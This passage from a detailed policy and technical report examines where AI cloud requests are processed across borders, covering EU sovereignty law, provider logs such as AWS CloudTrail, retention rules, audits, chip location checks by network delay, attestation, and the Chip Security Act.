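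Customers who choose a sovereign cloud also face delays and have less choice. France's national health data platform went to Microsoft's cloud after 2019 as a two-year temporary measure. According to the Senate summary, a French alternative seemed to meet the security requirements but would have taken five to eight months longer, and six years later the platform was still with Microsoft. In 2026 the platform chose Scaleway, according to French software companies that testified in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026). A hospital choosing a sovereign cloud for AI faces a similar trade-off, since Amazon's European cloud offers fewer models than its ordinary regions.

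### Writing foreign control into EU law

French legislators now treat keeping data in the EU and protecting it from foreign law as separate requirements. A bill on public cloud contracts would originally have required buyers to do both, with the second covering foreign laws that have extraterritorial reach. According to the Assemblée nationale, the Senate's law committee found legal difficulties in that wording and tied the bill to France's existing rules on sensitive data.

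A previous attempt to set such a rule for the whole EU failed. Earlier drafts of a European cloud security certificate would have required providers at the highest level to be immune from non-EU law, but a 2024 draft dropped the requirement after several governments objected.

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the framework's criteria would help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, which could ease the shortages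 that cause prompts to be sent abroad.

The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on November 18. Several European organizations support it, while critics, most of them from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. That criticism has some force, because an American company that built a data center in Lyon and hired only French engineers would still be American. If the highest levels exclude foreign control, most of the companies with the strongest models could sell at those levels only through a licensee.

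The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in November that sovereignty had begun to affect procurement criteria and contract awards. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assembly that the Commission had chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for its own sensitive needs. Contracts like these may change the market sooner than the proposed Act, because a public buyer can refuse a supplier without proving that it broke any rule.

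### Rules that follow the market

Two European laws apply to companies abroad regardless of who owns them. Article 3 of the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an organization's establishment in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union." It therefore covers the Lyon hospital on all three routes. The regulation also covers organizations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. A Boston company that sold online consultations to patients in France would have to comply even if it never used a European server.

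Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers developers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers the hospital, as an organization in the EU that uses an AI system. Providers and users of AI systems outside the EU are covered if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union."

The output test matters for work that a European organization sends abroad. If the Lyon hospital sent scans to a laboratory in Boston, and the laboratory ran its own AI system in Virginia and returned a report, the hospital would be using the output in France. Without the test, the hospital could avoid the Act by outsourcing the analysis. The Act's introductory text refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, so the laboratory would have a good defense if a Boston patient happened to carry a report to Lyon. It is less clear how a court would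 treat a company that knew its output often ended up in Europe but did not intend it to.

The Act's requirements depend on the system's purpose. Duties are probably light for software that drafts discharge letters, but the Act lists ranking emergency patients by urgency as a high-risk use. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The same territorial test applies to all these duties, so a hospital that uses AI for triage can't avoid the later ones by routing its prompts to Virginia.

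A broad territorial rule doesn't guarantee that a state can collect a fine. The CNIL fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no European office and disputes that the GDPR applies to it. Regulators have much more leverage over Amazon and Microsoft, which have offices, data centers and large contracts in Europe. The GDPR and the AI Act both require many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators a contact there but may not give them any assets to collect from.

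### Does routing defeat jurisdiction?

The claim is right about rules that depend on where the machine is. If a country regulates AI mainly by inspecting local data centers or intercepting traffic there, a provider can weaken that power by sending requests elsewhere, perhaps without intending to. National storage rules have the same weakness when a router places copies abroad. Most of the other rules discussed here still apply to the large providers. Amazon remains subject to American warrants wherever it routes a request, and the Lyon hospital remains subject to the GDPR whichever data center is used.

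Routing can also make another country's law apply to a request. If a clinic in Ohio uses a global profile, its request may run in Frankfurt because the provider's Ohio servers are busy. According to the European Data Protection Board, the clinic doesn't fall under the GDPR merely because its provider processes the data there. But the provider's European establishment has to meet the GDPR's duties for processors, including those on security and on transfers back to the United States, so an American patient's notes can gain some European protection.

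Routing could also expose the Lyon hospital's prompts to less welcome governments. Amazon's commercial regions include Mumbai, and according to the Senate summary, China and India have passed laws similar to the American ones. India could already pressure Amazon's local staff, so a prompt passing through Mumbai changes little if no copy stays there. A copy kept there to detect abuse changes more, because Indian police can search for it under Indian law.

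## What records show about where a request ran

A hospital that wants to know whether a copy of its notes is in Mumbai first has to find out where the model ran. The software vendor can search its Amazon account, an auditor can examine Amazon's procedures, and a regulator can order both companies to hand over their records. Most of the evidence any of them would get is Amazon's own record of what it did.

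### An entry from Zurich

Amazon logs calls to its cloud services in a system called CloudTrail. In its guide for Swiss customers, AWS reproduced part of an entry for a request made in Zurich. Here it is in simplified form:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | October 7, 2025, 07:01:49 UTC | Time of the call, by Amazon's clock |
| eventName | ConverseStream | A request for an answer that arrives piece by piece |
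| awsRegion | eu-central-2 | Zurich, which recorded the call |
| modelId | EU profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model and territory the customer chose |
| inferenceRegion | eu-south-2 | Spain, where the model ran |

According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, "inferenceRegion" gives the region where inference ran and "awsRegion" gives the region that recorded the event. An auditor who sorted the log by "awsRegion" would therefore count this request as Swiss. Amazon writes the entry only in the source region, so a search of the customer's records for the Spanish region would not find it.

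The entry proves that Amazon's software recorded Spain as the destination. This is reasonable evidence for everyday purposes because the software wrote it automatically, before any dispute, but all of its information comes from Amazon. It names only a region, which contains several data centers, and gives no reason why Zurich didn't handle the request. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that the time also comes from a clock on the provider's machine. The vendor can check that time against its own clock but has no similar way to check the location.

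CloudTrail can also help detect whether a log was edited later. If a customer turns on integrity validation, AWS regularly delivers a signed summary of the log files, and a file changed afterward will no longer match it. The hospital could use this to check that the vendor hadn't altered the entries before handing them over. It wouldn't help if AWS had recorded the wrong region, because AWS produces both the log and the summary.

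### Gaps in Amazon's records

CloudTrail keeps a searchable history for 90 days. A customer who wants to keep entries longer has to set up a "trail" in advance to copy them into storage. The EU's data protection supervisor took almost three years to reach its first decision on the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. In an investigation that long, a vendor that relied on the 90-day history would lose the earliest entries well before the decision.

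When Bedrock sends an answer piece by piece, it writes another entry at the end with the token counts. In AWS's example, a request recorded in Oregon ran in Virginia, where the model read 18,694 tokens and wrote 356. The later entry also names the destination, but in a different place from the first, so a search written for one kind of entry can miss the other. Counting both entries overstates the number of requests.

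Amazon has also added a newer address for Bedrock, bedrock-mantle, which accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* says that CloudTrail doesn't log inference there unless customers turn the logging on and pay for it, and its sample log entry has no field for the destination. A vendor that switched addresses to simplify its code might therefore lose its location records without noticing, and a monitoring tool that looks for the old service name would find no activity.

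CloudTrail logs Bedrock's content filter in separate entries, which are also off by default. AWS's example entry gives the region that recorded the event but no destination region, although Amazon can run the filter in another region. The Zurich entry therefore shows where the model ran, but not where the filter processed the same text.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a fuller, optional log that records each request with its complete prompt and answer. The only region in AWS's list of fields is the one where the customer made the call, but the actual logs seem to contain more. Panther's *Amazon Bedrock Model Invocation*, documentation from a security company that processes such logs, lists an "inferenceRegion" field. In Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases now supports cross-region inference*, an engineer who called Bedrock from Oregon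 also found the field in the log.

This log would help the hospital because a vendor can attach its own labels to each request. If the vendor added the reference number of every discharge letter, it could find out where a given letter ran in minutes. But as Amazon has built the log, the vendor can't get this evidence without keeping a second copy of every patient's notes, which it then has to protect.

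### Copies in the destination region

AWS's Swiss guide stated in 2025 that prompts and outputs existed "in memory only" in the destination region. By November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* listed exceptions for some models. The table compares these with an older Claude model that has no exceptions.

| Model on Bedrock | What Amazon keeps to detect abuse | For how long |
|---|---|---|
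| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's closed models | Prompts and outputs that an automatic classifier flags | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |

Amazon stores these copies in the destination region. It may also keep an image if the system detects apparent child sexual abuse material, whichever model is used. For the closed OpenAI models, eligible customers can ask for no retention. Some Claude customers have an exemption until December 31, 2026, after which Amazon plans to let them supply their own encryption keys and storage.

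European customers can use Fable 5.1 only through global routing, so AWS could store a 30-day copy of a French patient's notes in any commercial region. AWS warns that this may include regions the customer never enabled. The "inferenceRegion" field in CloudTrail is the vendor's best indication of which country holds the copy.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can refuse retention by choosing the setting "none," which makes Bedrock reject any request to a model that requires keeping a copy. The setting applies to one region at a time. If the vendor sets it in Paris and later moves its program to Ireland, each model's default applies in Ireland until someone sets it there too. A company-wide policy can forbid every other setting, which guards against careless changes, but someone must still configure each region.

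The vendor can test this control by calling Fable 5 and checking for an error, but has no comparable way to test whether Amazon deletes a copy after 30 days.

The location field also doesn't show who else received the text. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October, Amazon kept the copies itself and described the sharing option as a legacy setting with no effect. A request that ran in Ireland in June would show the same region as one that ran there in October, although Anthropic had a copy of the June request.

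### What other providers record

Amazon's records are more precise than those of its main competitors, judging by what each company documents.

| Provider | What a customer can look up afterward | Place it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, main address | A log entry for each request | Region that ran the model |
| Microsoft | A region label in each response, and usage totals by region | Apparently the region of the customer's own resource |
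| Google Cloud | The address the program called | The territory promised for that address, or none for the global one |
| OpenAI API | The address the program called | The same |
| Anthropic API | A field in each response | "us" or "global" |

The evidence on Microsoft's label comes from a cloud engineer's test in Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), which found a field reading "East US" in the technical data that Azure returns with each answer. According to the post, this field gives the location of the Azure resource that the customer called. If so, a worldwide deployment created in France would show France even if the model ran in Texas. Microsoft's usage metrics also break down requests and tokens by region, but only as totals per minute, which are too coarse to trace a single request.

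A label like that could reinforce a mistake customers already make. In *Request for Clarification on Azure OpenAI Global Standard Deployment*, Azimi (2025) asked Microsoft on behalf of a German company which countries might process its data. Azimi assumed that a Global Standard deployment runs the model in the region the customer selected. It doesn't, but someone who checked the label would probably conclude that it does.

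Customers who use Google's global address cannot look up where a request ran. For Google's other addresses, the evidence is a record of which address was used and Google's promise about where it processes requests sent there. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* says single-region addresses are sufficient for ordinary rules such as the GDPR, but tells customers with certain US defense workloads to use the US-wide address instead.

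Anthropic returns an "inference_geo" field with each answer and presents it as a way to check where inference ran. For a worldwide request, the field presumably reads "global," which doesn't identify a country. For a US-only request, it confirms that Anthropic applied the setting. The field doesn't cover image conversion or code execution, whose location depends on a separate setting.

OpenAI's customers have less information about where their requests ran. In *Data Residency & Latency Effect?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described unexplained delays. Half of the requests took less than 621 milliseconds, while the slowest 1 percent took more than 1,504. Prompt length explained only about 19 percent of the difference. The customer suspected that OpenAI was routing requests around the world but couldn't find in the logs which region had handled them, and so could only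 guess from the delays.

OpenAI says its residency promise for ChatGPT also doesn't cover "logs without content" and other metadata. If OpenAI records where it processed a European hospital's request, it is free to keep that record outside Europe.

### What auditors test

Cloud providers answer compliance questions mainly with third-party reports. The best known is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. The provider describes its own controls, so the auditor tests routing only if the provider has listed a control for it.

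Even then, the auditor would probably test the procedure. A typical control might require two engineers to approve any change to the routing software. The auditor would pick perhaps 25 changes and check that each had two approvals. If they all did, the control would pass without the auditor checking where any prompt went.

Sampling the prompts themselves would work poorly at that scale. Suppose a fault sends one request in a thousand outside Europe. The chance that a random sample of *n* requests contains none of them is

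$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.999^{\,n}$$

If one request in 1,000 runs outside the permitted region, an auditor who samples 25 at random has a 97.5 percent chance of finding none of them. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. A computer could check every request, but it would read each destination from the provider's own log. If the fault that misrouted the requests also affected the log, a complete check would find nothing either.

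Auditors for ISO 27001, an international standard, certify that a company has a working system for managing security risks. The standard doesn't require data to stay in any country. ISO 27018, a companion standard for personal data in the cloud, asks providers to document the countries where they might store it. That list may not include the country where a request ran, because inference can take place where the provider stores nothing.

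Germany's C5 catalog, which the Federal Office for Information Security wrote for cloud services, comes closest to addressing where a request ran. Accounting firms test providers against it. One criterion in the 2020 version requires that customers can choose, from the options in the contract, where the provider processes and stores their data, and that the cloud's architecture ensures this. To test this properly, an auditor would have to examine how the router enforces a geographic limit. German law requires a C5 report for cloud services that handle patients' data, so a hospital in Freiburg could ask for one and read how the auditor tested this. The report covers the system and a sample of cases, so it would not show where the hospital's own requests ran.

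Amazon also cites a European code of conduct for cloud infrastructure companies from the trade group CISPE, according to *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* (2026), a summary of an AWS post. The code requires companies to let customers choose to keep their data in Europe, so a provider can comply fully even if it processes prompts in Virginia for a customer who chose global routing.

### Audit rights, banks and supervisors

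Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to give its customer all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits and inspections. But standard cloud contracts usually steer customers toward the third-party reports, because a provider can't let thousands of customers into its data centers. A six-doctor practice has the same right to audit as a large bank but could hardly afford to use it.

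Banks have stronger tools under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, it has required contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers to name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data. The supplier must give notice before changing them. Banks must also keep a register of these contracts for their supervisors, including where data is stored and processed. For critical or important functions, the bank and its supervisors must have the right to inspect the supplier.

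Under these rules, a bank in Lyon that used Amazon's global profile would have to name every commercial region, and Amazon can add more. If the bank used the EU profile, it could list seven regions in its contract and know that the list wouldn't change. DORA therefore affects routing mostly by making banks choose a narrower option before they send any requests.

The EU's financial supervisors can check more than paperwork. In November 2025, they named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers, including the European companies of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead supervisor can demand information from these suppliers, inspect their premises and impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. An inspector could use these powers to compare the router's log with the network records in Spain and the job records on the Spanish machines.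 Amazon owns all these records, but separate systems produce them, so a bug in one would probably cause a mismatch. No supervisor appears to have published the results of such a comparison.

Data protection authorities also have inspection powers, and theirs cover hospitals. But their inspections usually start with a complaint, and a patient in Lyon has no reason to complain about routing that nobody can see.

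### Software that calls other software

The CloudTrail entry for the Lyon letter is in the vendor's account, where the hospital can't read it. The hospital also has no contract with Amazon. Under Article 28, the vendor needs the hospital's authorization to use Amazon, must impose the same data protection duties on Amazon, and remains fully liable to the hospital if Amazon fails to meet them. The hospital can therefore make a claim against the vendor without working out whose software was at fault. It still has to show that something went wrong, and to do that it has to ask the vendor for the log.

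Software vendors typically publish a list of the companies that process data for them. An entry such as "Amazon Web Services, Luxembourg" gives the supplier's address but not the places where Amazon runs the model.

A request can leave the country of the customer's region even when one company sells every layer of the service. Amazon built its programming assistant, Amazon Q Developer, on Bedrock. At the start of 2025, according to Amazon's documentation page *Cross region inference in Amazon Q Developer*, the assistant processed customers' data in the United States wherever they used it, with an exception for a tool that writes database queries. It would have processed code from a programmer working in Amazon's Frankfurt region in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, because the assistant's designers had chosen the routing.

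AWS still warns that its other services may use cross-region inference and refers customers to the documentation for each one. For example, Bedrock Knowledge Bases lets a model answer questions from a company's own data. When that data is in a structured database, the service picks the processing region within the same geography, according to AWS's *Cross-region inference for knowledge bases with structured data store*. A vendor that chose an in-region model for drafting letters could end up sending lab results to another country if it added this feature to look them up.

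Tools that sit between a program and several model providers add another set of defaults. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI applications, keeps a registry of models that marks some of Google's as global. According to its documentation, customers who want those models to stay in the United States need to change the web address for Google's service, because selecting an American region in the settings isn't enough. A marketplace such as OpenRouter passes each request to one of several companies that host the same model, and by default favors the cheaper ones. Two letters written a minute apart could then go to different companies and countries, and the vendor would need records from the marketplace and each host to trace them.

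Retention rules pass along the same chain in the other direction, from the model developer to the customer. Anthropic applies its retention requirement for the Fable models to customers who use them through Amazon, Google Cloud or Microsoft, including many who had arranged for no retention. A hospital might learn of such a change only if its vendor reads the notice and passes it on.

### What a useful record would contain

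Amazon's entry lacks a few details needed to establish where the Lyon letter was processed. The router already has most of them when it chooses where to send the request.

| Item | Why the hospital needs it | Amazon's CloudTrail entry |
|---|---|---|
| Destination site | Determines whose police can search the machine | Region only |
| Start and end times | Show whether an exception for busy hours applied | One time, from Amazon's clock |
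| Exact model version | Determines which retention rule applied | Model or profile name |
| Reason for routing | Shows whether the home region was really full | None |
| Copies kept, with place and deletion date | Show where the text remains | None |
| The vendor's own reference number | Connects the entry to one letter | Only in the optional full log |
| Signature by someone other than the router | Makes a false or altered entry harder to produce | Amazon's own signature, if enabled |

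Recording why a request was moved matters most when a contract allows exceptions for busy hours, as with Microsoft's flex routing. Otherwise, a customer can't tell whether a request moved because of peak demand or because another machine was cheaper. Providers may resist recording the reason, because thousands of "home region full" entries would reveal to customers and competitors how short of capacity each region is. A short code in the customer's private log would reveal less than a public report, though a large customer could still work out the pattern.

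The signature is harder to arrange, because Amazon runs the router, the machines in Spain and the log. An outside timestamping service could sign a summary of each day's entries without seeing any prompts, and EU law presumes that timestamps from approved services are accurate. Amazon could then no longer rewrite an entry after a dispute began, but an entry that was wrong when Amazon created it would still get a valid signature. To catch that error, the signer would have to know where the request ran independently of the router. A separate company that operated the destination could do this, as Thales could in France for its cloud built on Google's technology. The chip itself could also do it if its hardware could prove its location.

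## Proving where a chip is and what ran on it

A GPU has no part that measures its own location, and satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data center. An inspector who doesn't want to rely on the owner's word can measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

### Distance from delay

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the answer *t* milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance twice. The chip is therefore no farther away than

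$$d_{\max} = 100\,t \text{ kilometers}$$

Researchers call the server a landmark because its exact location must be known. The landmark sends a new random number each time, so a recording of an old answer won't work, and the chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip holds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this challenge-response protocol with several landmarks at once. Every millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 kilometers to the distance bound, so a good design does the slow cryptography before or after the timed part.

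Suppose Amazon tells the hospital in Lyon that a particular chip is in Frankfurt, and three landmarks test it.

| Landmark | Round trip (ms) | The chip must be within |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 7 | 700 km of Paris |
| Zurich | 5 | 500 km of Zurich |
| Frankfurt | 1 | 100 km of Frankfurt |

The first two circles overlap across a large part of western Europe that includes Frankfurt, Lyon and Milan, so they don't show which country the chip is in. The third circle lies wholly inside Germany, which makes the other two unnecessary. A chip in Virginia, about 6,500 kilometers from Frankfurt, would have needed at least 65 milliseconds to respond to the landmark there.

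In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the method on GPUs rented from cloud companies. For one machine, supposedly in Sofia, they had only 30 usable measurements from distant points, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. They could rule out nine of 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik. For another machine they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, and 169 of the devices responded. One device's time was physically impossible, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location, so they discarded it. The rest placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 kilometers from it.

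A fast reply is evidence that a chip is nearby, since it is hard to fake. Owners can always delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away. Regulators would therefore have to make owners prove that their chips are in a permitted place, and treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate.

Signals travel at 200,000 kilometers per second in glass fiber but about 50 percent faster through air, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list unusually fast private links and control of the landmark among the ways to mislead the measurement. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely and a registry that ties each chip to a declared site.

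### Singapore, Johor and Hanoi

The center of Singapore is only about 20 kilometers from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, where companies have built many data centers. To show that a chip was on the Singapore side, a landmark in the city center would need to receive a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds. With a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, the best result from Alpay and Alpay, the chip could be anywhere in Singapore or Johor Bahru, or on some Indonesian islands. A bank that had promised to process its data only in Singapore could not use such a test to confirm that it had done so.

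The same test would be very useful to an American export official. The nearest part of China is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 19 milliseconds cannot be in China. The official doesn't need to know whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, since the United States embargoes neither. The test is harder to use in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer in under 1.5 milliseconds.

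Such short times are difficult to achieve over ordinary internet connections. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), an earlier proposal for checking the location of websites, cites research that the edges of the network add about 5 milliseconds, which would widen a circle by 500 kilometers. Large data centers usually have much better connections, but a regulator would still need landmarks inside or beside the main data center hubs.

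### Timing a chatbot's reply

The same arithmetic can't show the hospital where the discharge letter itself was written. The first words arrive a second or so after the doctor sends the notes, but most of that time is spent computing, and the amount varies from request to request. A variation of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 30,000 kilometers. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so any reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds is consistent with a machine anywhere in the world.

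A customer on OpenAI's developer forum tried to infer routing from delays, and the difference in delay between a typical request and the slowest ones was equivalent to 88,300 kilometers.

Repeating the test has limited value because the router chooses a machine again for every request. If the vendor sent a thousand short prompts and the fastest answer came back in 40 milliseconds, the machine that produced it was within 4,000 kilometers, but the other 999 prompts could have run elsewhere. A landmark's message avoids this problem because it goes to one known chip and requires almost no computing.

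### What attestation proves

The landmark needs attestation to confirm which chip is answering. Nvidia puts a secret key into each of its recent data center GPUs and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When someone sends the chip a random number, the chip returns a signed report with its identity and measurements of its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from a file, and altering the file changes the hash. The verifier checks that the certificate traces back to Nvidia's master key and that the hashes match published values.

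The cloud provider holds neither the chip's key nor Nvidia's, so it can't produce a report for a chip it doesn't have. The customer has to trust Nvidia instead, and trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding a secure processor to AI chips, notes that location checks need only a reliable proof of identity. Stronger physical protection of the key would make those checks much more trustworthy than they are on current hardware.

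Confidential computing relies on the same signatures. The hospital's software would first check the report, then encrypt the doctor's notes so that only that machine could read them. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that confidential computing reduced throughput on Nvidia's H100 by 4 to 8 percent, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. That is less than the surcharge of about 10 percent that several providers add for keeping requests inside a border.

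None of this proves where a chip is. An H100 in Frankfurt and one in Virginia running the same software will sign reports that differ only in the chips' identities. A provider could write "Frankfurt" into the software's settings, and the chip would sign that too, but the signature would prove only that someone had entered it. To release decryption keys only to machines in Europe, a key service would therefore have to check both the chip's signed report and its answers to nearby landmarks.

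### From a chip to a request

Even if every Amazon chip in Frankfurt passed an hourly location check, the checks wouldn't show which chip had generated the letter. A registry of chips wouldn't show that either.

A signed receipt could provide the missing evidence. The machine that generated the letter would sign a short record with a key whose public half appears in the chip's attestation report. The record would contain the time and hashes of the prompt, the letter, the model's weights and the software. The software vendor could check the prompt and letter hashes against its own copies, then look up the latest location check for that chip. The vendor would have to do this itself because the hospital never sees the full prompt, which includes instructions that the vendor's program adds to the doctor's notes. The provider logs described earlier contain no such signature.

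A daily check of a chip's location would be enough to support a receipt signed later that day. A router can send requests to another country within milliseconds, but moving a rack of GPUs from Frankfurt to Virginia takes days.

A large model may need eight or more GPUs to produce one answer, and some providers process the prompt on one group of machines and generate the answer on another. The receipt would have to cover all of that hardware. The content filter would need its own receipt.

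Even a complete receipt wouldn't prove that the notes went nowhere else. A machine in Frankfurt could write the letter and also send a copy of the notes abroad. To rule that out, an expert would have to read the software and confirm that it doesn't send copies. The hash in the receipt would then show that the reviewed version had handled the request. One careful review would cover every request that version handled, which would be a much better use of an auditor's time than sampling 25 changes to the routing code.

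The alternative is to encrypt requests so that a machine in the wrong place can't read them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has run some AI features for iPhones since 2024, encrypts each request on the phone for a set of servers whose software Apple publishes for inspection, so the load balancer in between can't read what it forwards. Apple's design controls which software can read a request, but not which country that software runs in. If a provider gave decryption keys only to machines that had recently passed a European location check, a faulty router could still send the Lyon notes to Virginia, but the machine there couldn't read them. An attested router, whose signed software includes the list of permitted regions, would give weaker protection, because the customer would have to trust that the software had no faults.

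### Checking the model from its output

A receipt that names a model is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. Several research groups have looked for ways to check the output directly. Providers do sometimes serve something other than the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights, and eleven of the endpoints gave a different distribution of answers. With about ten samples per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77 percent of the time.

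Methods that require the provider's cooperation are much more accurate. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues had the provider save a compressed summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same weights runs the finished text through the model once, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the values. In their experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

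Reruns also differ slightly when the provider is honest, because GPUs round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having the provider and verifier use the same random seed, which leaves very little freedom in the choice of each token. The provider doesn't have to save anything extra. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

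These methods can't show the hospital where its request ran, because the weights are the same in Frankfurt and Virginia and a correct answer looks the same from either place. They also need a verifier with the weights, which for a closed model such as Claude means the developer, the cloud provider or an auditor they give access to. The checks are useful for confirming the model named in a receipt, but evidence of location has to come from the chip.

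A customer who rents a whole GPU can also try to identify the chip. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that fingerprints a chip by measuring tiny differences in how long each of its parts takes to reach memory. The fingerprint hardly changed over six hours at full load, and it distinguished two chips with 100 percent accuracy. Those chips were different products, which makes the task easier. For chips of the same product, Alpay and Alpay rely on other researchers' work.

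They combine the fingerprint with landmark timings so that one machine can't answer on behalf of another. This link is weaker than a cryptographic one because the sub-millisecond timing measures the host computer's network connection, and a full fingerprint takes seconds to collect. Someone who only calls a model through an interface, as the Lyon vendor does, can't run the program.

| Evidence | Which chip | Which software or model | Where | Which request |
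|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark timing with a signed answer | Yes | No | Within a radius | No |
| Attestation report | Yes | Software | No | No |
| Signed receipt, with attestation | Yes | Both | No | Yes |
| Output check | No | Model | No | Yes |

The hospital would need the first three rows together to show that a chip in Germany wrote a particular letter.

### The Chip Security Act

Governments want to know where chips are mainly because of smuggling. A buyer in a country where US export rules allow the chips can resell them in a country where they don't. The Chip Security Act would make exporters show that the chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation.

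The bill has since become more flexible and slower. The original text is in the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further version for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

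| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification | Any approved method that can reveal illegal diversion | The same, as far as the Commerce Department's own study recommends it |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required | Required | Optional |
| Study of stronger methods | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |

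Under the June text, Commerce could accept evidence from on-site audits, statements from a trusted company, landmark checks, or another method it finds convincing. It could also vary the methods by region and company. Stronger methods would be optional, and Rehman calculated that companies might not have to adopt them until about four years after the act passes.

The second kind of evidence matters most for the large cloud companies. A US-headquartered company could periodically certify that all its chips remain under its own secure control, and Commerce could accept that in place of any technical measurement. Amazon could probably comply in Frankfurt this way without using any landmarks. The act also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so even if it worked perfectly, it would give the hospital no evidence about a request that ran in Virginia. The evidence from Frankfurt would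 go to Commerce, not the hospital.

Rehman points out that the audit option calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, and a company that knows the date can prepare. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers to satisfy inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A signed response from a working chip would have been much harder to fake.

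Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to deliver a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country. The extra work would be small because data centers already replace failed GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 chips.

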